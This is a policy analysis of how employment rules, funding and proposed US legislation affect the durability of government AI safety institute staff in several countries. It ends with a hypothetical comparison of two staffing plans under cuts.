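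A contract agent at specialist level serves nine months on probation. After that, the Commission must give reasons and notice to end the contract early. The notice period is usually one month for each year served, up to three months. The employee can complain to the Commission and then take the case to the EU's General Court. This process is slow, but the court is independent of the Commission.

Pay follows scales that apply across the EU institutions. Staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and many who move to Brussels receive an expatriation allowance, so their take-home pay is better than a middling gross salary suggests. But the Commission has little room to pay an exceptional engineer much more than colleagues in the same grade, and the scales have no equivalent of the British allowance.

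An AI Office specialist's job is therefore fairly secure from month to month, but specialists must leave when they reach the time limit, however well they perform. Someone who joined in late 2024 must leave by late 2030 unless they have won a permanent post or another kind of contract. The office did much of its recruiting in its first two years, so many of its specialists will reach the limit at around the same time.

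### Canada

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within the federal industry ministry, with C$50 million over five years and no statute of its own. Part of its research runs through CIFAR, a charity that funds academics. These academics keep their university jobs, so a federal layoff would not affect them directly, though they could lose their grants.

The institute's civil servants come under the general rules. A newcomer to a permanent post normally serves a year on probation. Term employees work to an end date, but a department must usually make them permanent after three years of continuous service. This rule gives staff more protection than the US institute's evaluators have, but it has two large exceptions. Time in a job funded by a temporary programme does not count towards the three years, and a department facing cuts can suspend the count. The institute is funded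 through a five-year programme, so the ministry might be able to use the first exception for anyone it hires on a term.

When the government cuts permanent posts, the affected employees receive either a guaranteed offer of another job or 120 days to choose among options that include a cash payment and a year's priority for other vacancies. These protections don't cover term employees, whose contracts a department can let expire or normally end early with a month's notice.

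Canada is now making cuts of this kind. The November 2025 budget planned to shrink the federal public service from its 2024 peak of about 368,000 people to about 330,000 by 2028–29. Departments usually cut term staff first because it is quick and cheap. The institute's original five years of funding also end in 2029, so it would have to argue for renewal when the reductions are due to be complete. The government has presented AI as a priority, which should help.

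### Japan, Singapore and South Korea

Japan set up its AI safety institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing public body that works on cybersecurity and digital skills. Several ministries take part, and much of the staff is on loan from ministries, the agency itself and companies. The first director, Akiko Murakami, came from the insurer Sompo Japan.

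A Japanese secondee remains an employee of the organisation that lent them and typically returns after two or three years, so the institute hardly needs dismissal rules for them. The agency's own employees are not civil servants, but ordinary labour law protects them strongly. A court will void a dismissal that lacks reasonable grounds, and people on successive fixed-term contracts can usually demand a permanent contract after five years (ten for many researchers).

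A government could empty the Japanese institute without dismissing anyone, because the ministries and companies that lend its staff would only have to recall them or stop sending replacements. These organisations normally pay seconded staff on their own scales, so secondment does not help the institute outbid AI companies. It does keep the knowledge in use, because an official who tests models for two years can still advise on them after returning to a ministry.

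Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in May 2024. The centre had opened in 2022 with S$50 million of government money. Its researchers are university employees, often on fixed-term contracts tied to a grant. The university can set its own salaries and hire internationally. Under Singapore's Employment Act, a manager or professional dismissed with notice can claim wrongful dismissal after six months' service, but an employer does not have to renew a contract when the grant ends. In practice, the public bodies that fund the centre would therefore decide whether to make cuts.

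South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large, established laboratory funded by the government. The AI Basic Act has given such an institute a basis in law since January 2026. Korean employers need just cause to dismiss someone, even early in the job, and a layoff requires an urgent business need and consultation with the workers. Fixed-term employees usually become permanent after two years, but this rule exempts people with doctorates and many researchers in public laboratories, who probably make up a large share of those who would test AI models.

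### The six systems compared

| System | Host and legal footing | Usual contract for specialists | Time until full protection | Pay | Easiest way to cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Directorate of a ministry; no statute | 24 months, extendable | Two years; six months from January 2027 | Allowance that can double the base salary | Let contracts expire |
| European Union | Part of the Commission; AI Act requires the work | Contract agent, up to six years | Nine months | Common EU scales | Decline to renew; wait for the limit |
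| Canada | Ministry; no statute | Term or permanent post; academics on grants | One year in a permanent post | Public service scales | Let terms and programme money end |
| Japan | Public agency | Secondment, often two or three years | Secondees keep their home employer's protection | Mostly the home employer's | Recall secondees |
| Singapore | University | Fixed-term research contract | Six months, for dismissal with notice | Set by the university | End the grant |
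| South Korea | Public laboratory; provided for in law | Laboratory post, permanent or fixed-term | Little or no waiting period | Set by the laboratory within its budget | Stop renewing contracts; cut the budget |

British evaluators probably start on contracts of the same length as American ones, but they have a better chance of extension and more ways to challenge a bad decision. No British government has yet tried to shrink its institute, so the institute's growth is weak evidence that the employment rules protected it. The same ministry could have let the 2024 contracts lapse in 2026 with only slightly more formality than NIST would have needed.

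In all six systems, an institute can lose people because somebody fails to renew a contract, a grant or a staff loan. This is easier to plan for than a mass dismissal. A director can see two years ahead that four posts end in the same autumn, recruit early and train the successors before the old staff leave. Nobody at NIST could have planned for the dismissals of February 2025. The Canadian and European limits give even longer warning, but they affect more people at once, and a director appointed in 2025 may no longer be there to deal with them in 2029 or 2030.

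Stronger rights for employees may also lead ministries to use more contractors. Genuine contractors cannot claim unfair dismissal, so a ministry could release them more easily than staff on 24-month contracts. If managers decide that a six-month qualifying period is too short to judge an engineer, they could bring in more specialists as contractors. DSIT's core department had 253 contractors on at least £245 a day at the end of March 2026, and 183 of them had been there for less than a year.

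## Which designs make a technical unit more durable?

A technical unit lasts longer when its staff have different employers and their terms end at different times, because one decision then affects only some of them. A statute makes a unit harder to close but does little to protect its staff. In 2026 Congress worked mostly on a statute, money and hiring powers for the US institute, and neither of the two main texts would limit dismissals during the trial period. No design can stop evaluators from resigning, though better pay may persuade some to stay.

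### A statute for the institute

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026) has gone further than any other bill. It would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish the institute inside NIST as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center would test American and foreign models under voluntary agreements and publish voluntary standards, but it could not regulate anyone. Its director would join White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

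The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 on 25 June 2026 by 29 votes to none. AIP's tracking page for the bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), showed no later action as of mid-November. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. H.R. 9363 will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

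The second text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), is a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would also write the institute into law, with 27 duties and much more money, but it would override many state AI laws. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Democrats and civil society groups criticized that provision, while some Republicans thought the draft's rules for AI companies could hold back innovation. An otherwise popular institute would therefore depend on a much more contested debate over the rest of the bill.

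In July Obernolte moved the draft's provisions on audits and incident reports into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A month later a Democratic member was still asking for a committee vote on it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). The institute also has a section in Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

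A statute would mainly protect the institute from closure. A secretary could no longer abolish it by announcement, and staff who lost their jobs could argue in court that the department had left the institute unable to perform its legal duties. This argument has worked, at least temporarily, for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 to supervise lenders. In April 2025 the bureau sent layoff notices to about 1,500 of its 1,700 staff. A federal judge halted the layoffs while she examined whether the remaining staff could do what the law required. Staff at the US institute could not make that argument today, because no statute lists the institute's duties.

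But neither text gives the institute's director a fixed term, limits the grounds for dismissing its staff, or sets a minimum number of employees. Neither mentions layoffs or trial periods. A department could keep a director and a handful of evaluators and still claim to be obeying the law.

Congress could write a stronger clause that protects the institute's ability to test models as well as its existence. After Hurricane Katrina, it passed a similar clause barring the Homeland Security Secretary from substantially reducing the capability of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) without a new law. Even with that clause in place, FEMA lost roughly a tenth of its workforce in the first half of 2025, mostly through voluntary exits.

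The National Science Foundation is the clearest evidence against relying on a statute. It has had a statute for 75 years and still lost about a third of its staff by January 2026, mainly because people accepted offers to leave. The President's budget for 2027 then proposed cutting its funding by nearly 55% and closing its directorate for the social sciences, according to COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). The House bill would cut funding by 20% and takes no position on closing the directorate. Congress can soften such cuts, but researchers have to decide whether to stay before they know what Congress will do.

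Both proposed laws for the institute would also expire, H.R. 9363 five years after enactment and the Great American draft after three. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, the institute would lose its legal basis in early 2030, the same year the evaluators it hired in 2026 reach their four-year limit.

### Protected money

H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately, usually every year, and it often appropriates less than it has authorised.

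Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure but worried about endangering the bill. Obernolte withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the institute needed. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, withdrew another amendment on appropriations and loan repayment, which may have concerned the federal technology fund's loan to the institute.

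The administration has asked for more than the bill would authorise. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) reports a 2027 request that would raise the institute's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million while cutting NIST's laboratory funding by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A House committee's version of the laboratory budget was slightly lower. If the cuts led NIST to stop hiring or lose personnel officers, the institute could have the money for new evaluators and no way to appoint them.

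Congress had not settled the 2027 figures by mid-November. The financial year began on 1 October, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release five of its funding bills for that year until 12 November. Until Congress finishes, agencies normally run on temporary funding at about the previous year's level, so a planned expansion has to wait.

The wording of an appropriation also matters. For 2026, Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI and, within that, "up to" $10 million on the institute, according to a statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ. Because "up to" sets only a maximum, NIST could have spent much less on the institute without departing from that direction. Changing "up to" to "no less than" would be the easiest protection listed here to adopt, though it would last only as long as the funding law.

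The Great American draft has two stronger protections. It would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 and let the institute keep any money it received until it was spent. It would also let the director collect fees from large AI developers and from the private auditors the institute would license, and spend them from a separate account without waiting for Congress. This would help most with expiring terms, because a manager could extend an evaluator's appointment without knowing next year's budget.

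Fees have protected federal staff before, but not reliably. Device companies' fees probably helped reverse the 2025 dismissals at the Food and Drug Administration's device centre, but fees did not help dismissed staff at its tobacco centre. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve instead of annual appropriations, but Congress nearly halved the limit on that funding in July 2025.

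Fees would also make the institute depend on the companies it tests. The draft reduces this risk by requiring the director to set fees through a public rule and to charge no more than the work costs. Still, only a few companies would pay the developers' share, and losing one could leave a noticeable gap in the institute's funding.

### Bars on layoffs

Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the Saving NIST's Workforce Act in July 2025. According to a summary on congress.wiki, the bill would have stopped NIST from making any reduction in force (RIF) until Congress passed full-year funding for 2026. It would not have affected other kinds of dismissal. The Senate sent the bill to a committee, where it stayed.

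The Act would have done little even if it had passed quickly. Trump signed the 2026 funding on 23 January, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026), so the bar would have lasted less than six months. NIST also lost its 700 or so positions without layoffs, so the Act would have saved none of them.

Congress can stop layoffs through legislation. The law that ended the government shutdown in November 2025 cancelled recent layoff notices and barred new ones until 30 January 2026. A Senate committee's recommendations for 2026 funding also included a directive to agencies on reductions in force, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations Bill Summary, Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025). Such directives usually carry political weight but, unlike statutes, do not bind agencies.

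Barring only layoffs could also shift cuts onto new staff. An agency that needs to save money and cannot abolish posts can still dismiss people in their trial period, decline to certify them or let fixed-term appointments expire. Most staff at a new institute could be removed in one of these ways. A useful bar would have to cover all of them, but it would then stop managers from correcting hiring mistakes.

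### Hiring powers and pay

H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary appoint scientists and engineers without following the usual rules on appointment, classification and pay. Their pay could go up to the Vice President's official salary, about $290,000, compared with a top salary of $197,200 in the institute's 2026 job advertisements. The Secretary could appoint no more than 15 people this way. NIST already has a similar power with the same limit.

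In the version Obernolte introduced, the limit applies to everyone appointed under the subsection, including ordinary staff. Read literally, that would cap the whole institute at 15 people, though the committee discussed it as a limit on technical experts. Obernolte offered an amendment to let the institute hire as many experts as it needed, but withdrew it because he could not say what the right number was. His draft with Trahan has no limit and would also remove NIST's existing one. Senate bill S. 3952 has a section on expanding the same hiring power.

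Of these designs, only higher pay directly addresses resignation. The British institute pays technical staff up to twice the ordinary civil service salary and has recruited more than 100, although AI companies still pay more. Fifteen American experts earning $290,000 each would cost about $5.8 million a year with pensions and insurance, more than half of the American institute's $10 million. At the midpoint of the 2026 salary range, they would cost about $3.2 million.

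Existing rules also allow a cheaper method. Federal agencies can generally offer a recruit or a valued employee an incentive of up to 25% of basic pay, which would be about $49,000 for somebody at the top of the institute's pay range. A recruit who accepts one has to agree to stay for a set period of up to four years, and normally has to repay part of the money if they leave early. An AI company could easily repay it for them, so the agreement would delay some departures but probably not the ones that matter most.

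These hiring powers could make staff easier to dismiss. People hired this way would usually be in the excepted service, with a two-year trial period instead of the one year for the institute's 2026 term jobs. Unless Congress addressed the trial period in the law, the most sought-after experts could go without protection for twice as long as their lower-paid colleagues.

The hiring power would not get around a freeze either. The bill would exempt the Secretary from other laws on appointments, but the Secretary would still answer to the President, who ordered the 2025 freeze.

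### End dates and certification

An institute can protect itself against expiring terms without a new law, because managers choose the length of each appointment. It could give some evaluators permanent posts and spread the others' end dates over several years, so that few terms expired at once.

A permanent core also preserves knowledge of how to get things done in government, such as setting up a secure computing system or negotiating with a company's lawyers. But permanent posts take longer to fill through ordinary competition, and they commit the budget for years. At NIST they can also carry three years' probation, so a permanent post may at first protect a specialist less than a term appointment would.

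Under the 2025 rules, an agency cannot certify anyone before the last 30 days of the trial period. The President could change this with another order, or Congress could by statute. The change would need to end the trial period on the day of certification, since otherwise the agency could certify someone in June and dismiss them in July.

Certifying staff after six months instead of a year would reduce the share on probation from 50% to 29% in a unit that doubles every year, but managers would have less time to judge recruits. Six months is probably enough to see whether an engineer can build a working test, but perhaps not whether a researcher can find a weakness that nobody has thought of. Managers could keep the full year for doubtful cases, so early certification would mainly help recruits who had already shown what they could do.

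In the meantime, an institute's managers can record each recruit's work as it happens, track the 30-day windows, and make sure that the official who signs the certifications has met the evaluators. They can also write down in advance why each post matters. The National Transportation Safety Board won its exemption from the 2025 dismissals after its chair listed the crashes her new investigators were working on. A similar list of the models and agreements that depend on each evaluator would take an AI institute a few days to make.

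### A wider competitive area

In a layoff, evaluators can claim other jobs only within their competitive area. If that area covered both the institute and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, an evaluator who lost their job could be considered for one in the laboratory, which has about 289 staff.

A wider area would also make closure slower. The department can use a shortcut when it abolishes every post in an area. If the area included the laboratory, closing only the institute would not qualify, because the laboratory's posts would remain. The department would then have to rank everyone and deal with their claims to other jobs.

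But the laboratory's staff would gain the same claims on evaluators' jobs. A long-serving software specialist with high ratings could displace a new evaluator after passing a skills assessment, so the institute's quality would depend on how demanding the assessment was. The department could also redraw the competitive area with OPM's approval, or without approval if it did so at least 90 days before sending layoff notices. The protection would therefore be fairly weak unless Congress fixed the area's boundary in law. It would have made no difference at NIST in 2025, because the agency laid nobody off, but it might have helped some of the 85 people who lost their jobs at 18F.

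### Evaluators employed elsewhere

Some of the people who work for an institute can be employed by another organisation. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories belong to the government, but universities or companies run them and employ the staff. Similarly, a non-profit or university usually runs each federally funded research and development centre under a renewable agreement of up to five years. The operator gets access to sensitive government data and has to avoid conflicts of interest. NIST set up a centre of this kind for cybersecurity in 2014.

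Evaluators in these organisations are outside the federal rules on trial periods, certification and layoffs, and a federal hiring freeze does not directly prevent the operator from replacing them. The operator can also pay more than the civil service. An institute that had some of its testing done there would still have access to the evaluators' skills if it lost its own staff. Canada already does this with some of its institute's research.

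These organisations depend on federal money, though, and lay people off when it falls. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs, cut about 530 jobs in February 2024 and about 550 more in October 2025. MITRE, a non-profit that runs several research centres for the government, laid off more than 400 people in 2025 after agencies cancelled contracts. Neither had to dismiss its newest staff first, but the people they laid off were no better protected against a loss of funding than civil servants would have been.

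Outside evaluators could run tests and interpret the results, but federal officials would still have to decide how the government should respond. AI companies would also have to agree to give another organisation access to unreleased models, and some might refuse, especially if that organisation also did paid work for a competitor. Other non-profits could take on less sensitive testing, but they seldom have the secure computers and cleared staff that a national laboratory has.

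Both the bill and the draft mention a weaker version of this idea. They would require an annual report to Congress on gaps in the institute's staff, with recommendations for filling them through temporary assignments and fellowships. H.R. 9363 would also allow exchanges of staff with similar institutes in friendly countries. Temporary assignments bring in new skills, but the lending organisation can end them, so they don't make the institute much more secure.

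### Written methods and shared tools

Good records reduce the loss when somebody leaves, though they do not protect anyone's job. The British institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, as open source in 2024. The US institute then adapted its tests of AI agents to work with Inspect and published the code. If every American evaluator resigned, their successors or researchers elsewhere could still run those tests. Similarly, former staff of 18F could keep using its guides after the government closed the team, because 18F had published them.

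Some of what an evaluator learns is harder to pass on, such as which approaches to a model are worth trying and which person at a company will answer a question quickly. Information from companies is often confidential, and H.R. 9363 would bar the institute from publishing it without their consent, so the institute would need detailed internal records as well as public tools. The June 2026 instruction to pause public reports on model reviews made these records more important.

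Shared tests also go out of date. New models can do things that old tests do not measure, and developers may train on published questions, deliberately or not. An institute could deal with the second problem by publishing the software and keeping the questions private. Documentation would still take evaluators' time away from testing, perhaps half a day a week, and a small unit with urgent work will be tempted to postpone it.

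### The case for easy exit

Some turnover is useful in this field. An institute that hired experts on chatbots in 2024 needed people who understood autonomous agents two years later. Governments are poor at predicting who will be good at a new kind of work. Many specialists would also accept two years in public service but not a career. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had this in mind when he spoke of "tours of duty" at the institute. Strong job protections could leave a future director with staff who lack the right skills, and with no money to hire others.

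A new administration may also have good reason to change what the institute does. The emphasis on Chinese models after 2025 was a political choice that officials were entitled to make. If the law made every evaluator's work permanent, the institute would adapt more slowly, which might lose it political support.

The argument is persuasive when people leave one at a time and the institute can replace them. It is much weaker for a mass dismissal during a hiring freeze, which brings in no new skills and removes the people who could have trained the next group. The 2025 dismissals selected staff by how recently they had arrived rather than by whether their knowledge was outdated.

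Staggered terms, quick hiring and partner laboratories let an institute change its staff regularly, and shared tools make each change easier. A bar on layoffs and a large permanent staff make change harder. A statute need not make much difference either way if Congress writes the institute's duties broadly.

| Design | Dismissal during trial | Expiry of a term | Layoff | Resignation | Main cost | Keeps staff easy to change? |
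|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute for the unit | No | No | Makes closure harder | No | Needs Congress; current texts expire | Mostly |
| Guaranteed money or fees | No | Helps with extensions | Helps if money is the reason | No | Less control for Congress; fees create dependence on companies | Yes |
| Bar on layoffs | No | No | Yes, while it lasts | No | Prevents useful reorganisation | No |
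| Special hiring and higher pay | No; may lengthen the trial | Only if the posts are permanent | No | Helps | High salaries in a small budget | Yes |
| Permanent core and staggered terms | Only once probation ends | Limits each loss | No | No | Slower hiring; long commitments | Mostly |
| Early certification | Yes, once certified | No | Staff join the ranking sooner | No | Less time to judge recruits; needs a rule change | Mostly |
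| Wider competitive area | No | No | Helps some staff find other posts | No | Other staff can claim evaluators' jobs | Mostly |
| Evaluators at a laboratory or non-profit | Yes | Yes, but contracts end | Yes, but funding cuts still reach them | Helps if pay is higher | Less direct control; companies must agree | Yes |
| Written methods and shared tools | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage | Staff time; tests go out of date | Yes |

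### Forty people under two staffing plans

Suppose an institute has 40 people, 20 of whom joined in July 2027 and 20 in July 2028. Their salaries, pensions and insurance would cost about $8.5 million a year at the midpoint of the 2026 salary range. In January 2029 a new administration freezes hiring for a year and dismisses everyone still in a trial period. Four people from the 2027 group resign early that year, and the freeze prevents the institute from replacing them. In July the administration lets every expiring term lapse.

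Under the all-term plan, the institute recruits 40 outside specialists on two-year terms, with one-year trials.

Under the mixed plan, it fills the 40 places in four ways, with half of each group arriving each July:

- 12 experienced NIST staff transfer into permanent posts, with their probation already complete;
- 8 outside specialists take permanent posts with one year's probation;
- 12 outside specialists take terms of two, three or four years, in equal numbers;
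- 8 specialists work for the institute from a national laboratory, which employs them.

One person from each of these four groups resigns, including a term employee on a three-year appointment.

| Stage | All-term plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029, before the cuts | 40 | 40 |
| After four resignations during the freeze | 36 | 36 |
| After the trial-period dismissals | 16 | 26 |
| After the July 2029 expiry | 0 | 24 |

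The all-term institute has nobody left by August, because the dismissals remove the 20 people who arrived in 2028 and the terms of the 16 who remain from 2027 expire. Under the mixed plan, the dismissals remove only four permanent recruits and six term employees, and two more people leave when their terms end. The 24 who remain are 11 former NIST staff, three permanent specialists, three term employees and seven people at the laboratory.

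The results depend on a few choices that look minor when the institute hires people.

| Change to the example | All-term plan | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| The agency spares staff in their trial period | 20 | 34 |
| Every term lasts four years from the start | 16 | 26 |
| Permanent specialists have three years' probation | 0 | 21 |
| The government ends the laboratory's contract | 0 | 17 |

Certifying everyone in the 2028 group before the dismissals began would have the same effect as sparing the trial staff. Combined with four-year terms, this early certification would leave 36 people under either plan at the end of 2029. The all-term institute's next two expiries would then come in 2031 and 2032, giving it more time to prepare.

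If the administration instead closed the institute through a layoff, it would eliminate every federal post under either plan. The laboratory's staff would still have an employer, though perhaps no government work, and the former NIST staff might find other posts at NIST if the competitive area were wide enough.

In years without cuts, the mixed plan provides 28 outside specialists instead of 40, and the NIST transfers would need time to learn how to test language models. After the cuts, it keeps 13 of those specialists, while the all-term plan keeps none. If one counts only specialists, the mixed plan has the higher expected number when the chance of a year with cuts is above 48%. If an experienced transfer is worth half a specialist, the threshold falls to about 24%. It would fall further if one counted the months an empty institute would need to recruit again, with nobody left to interview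 candidates.
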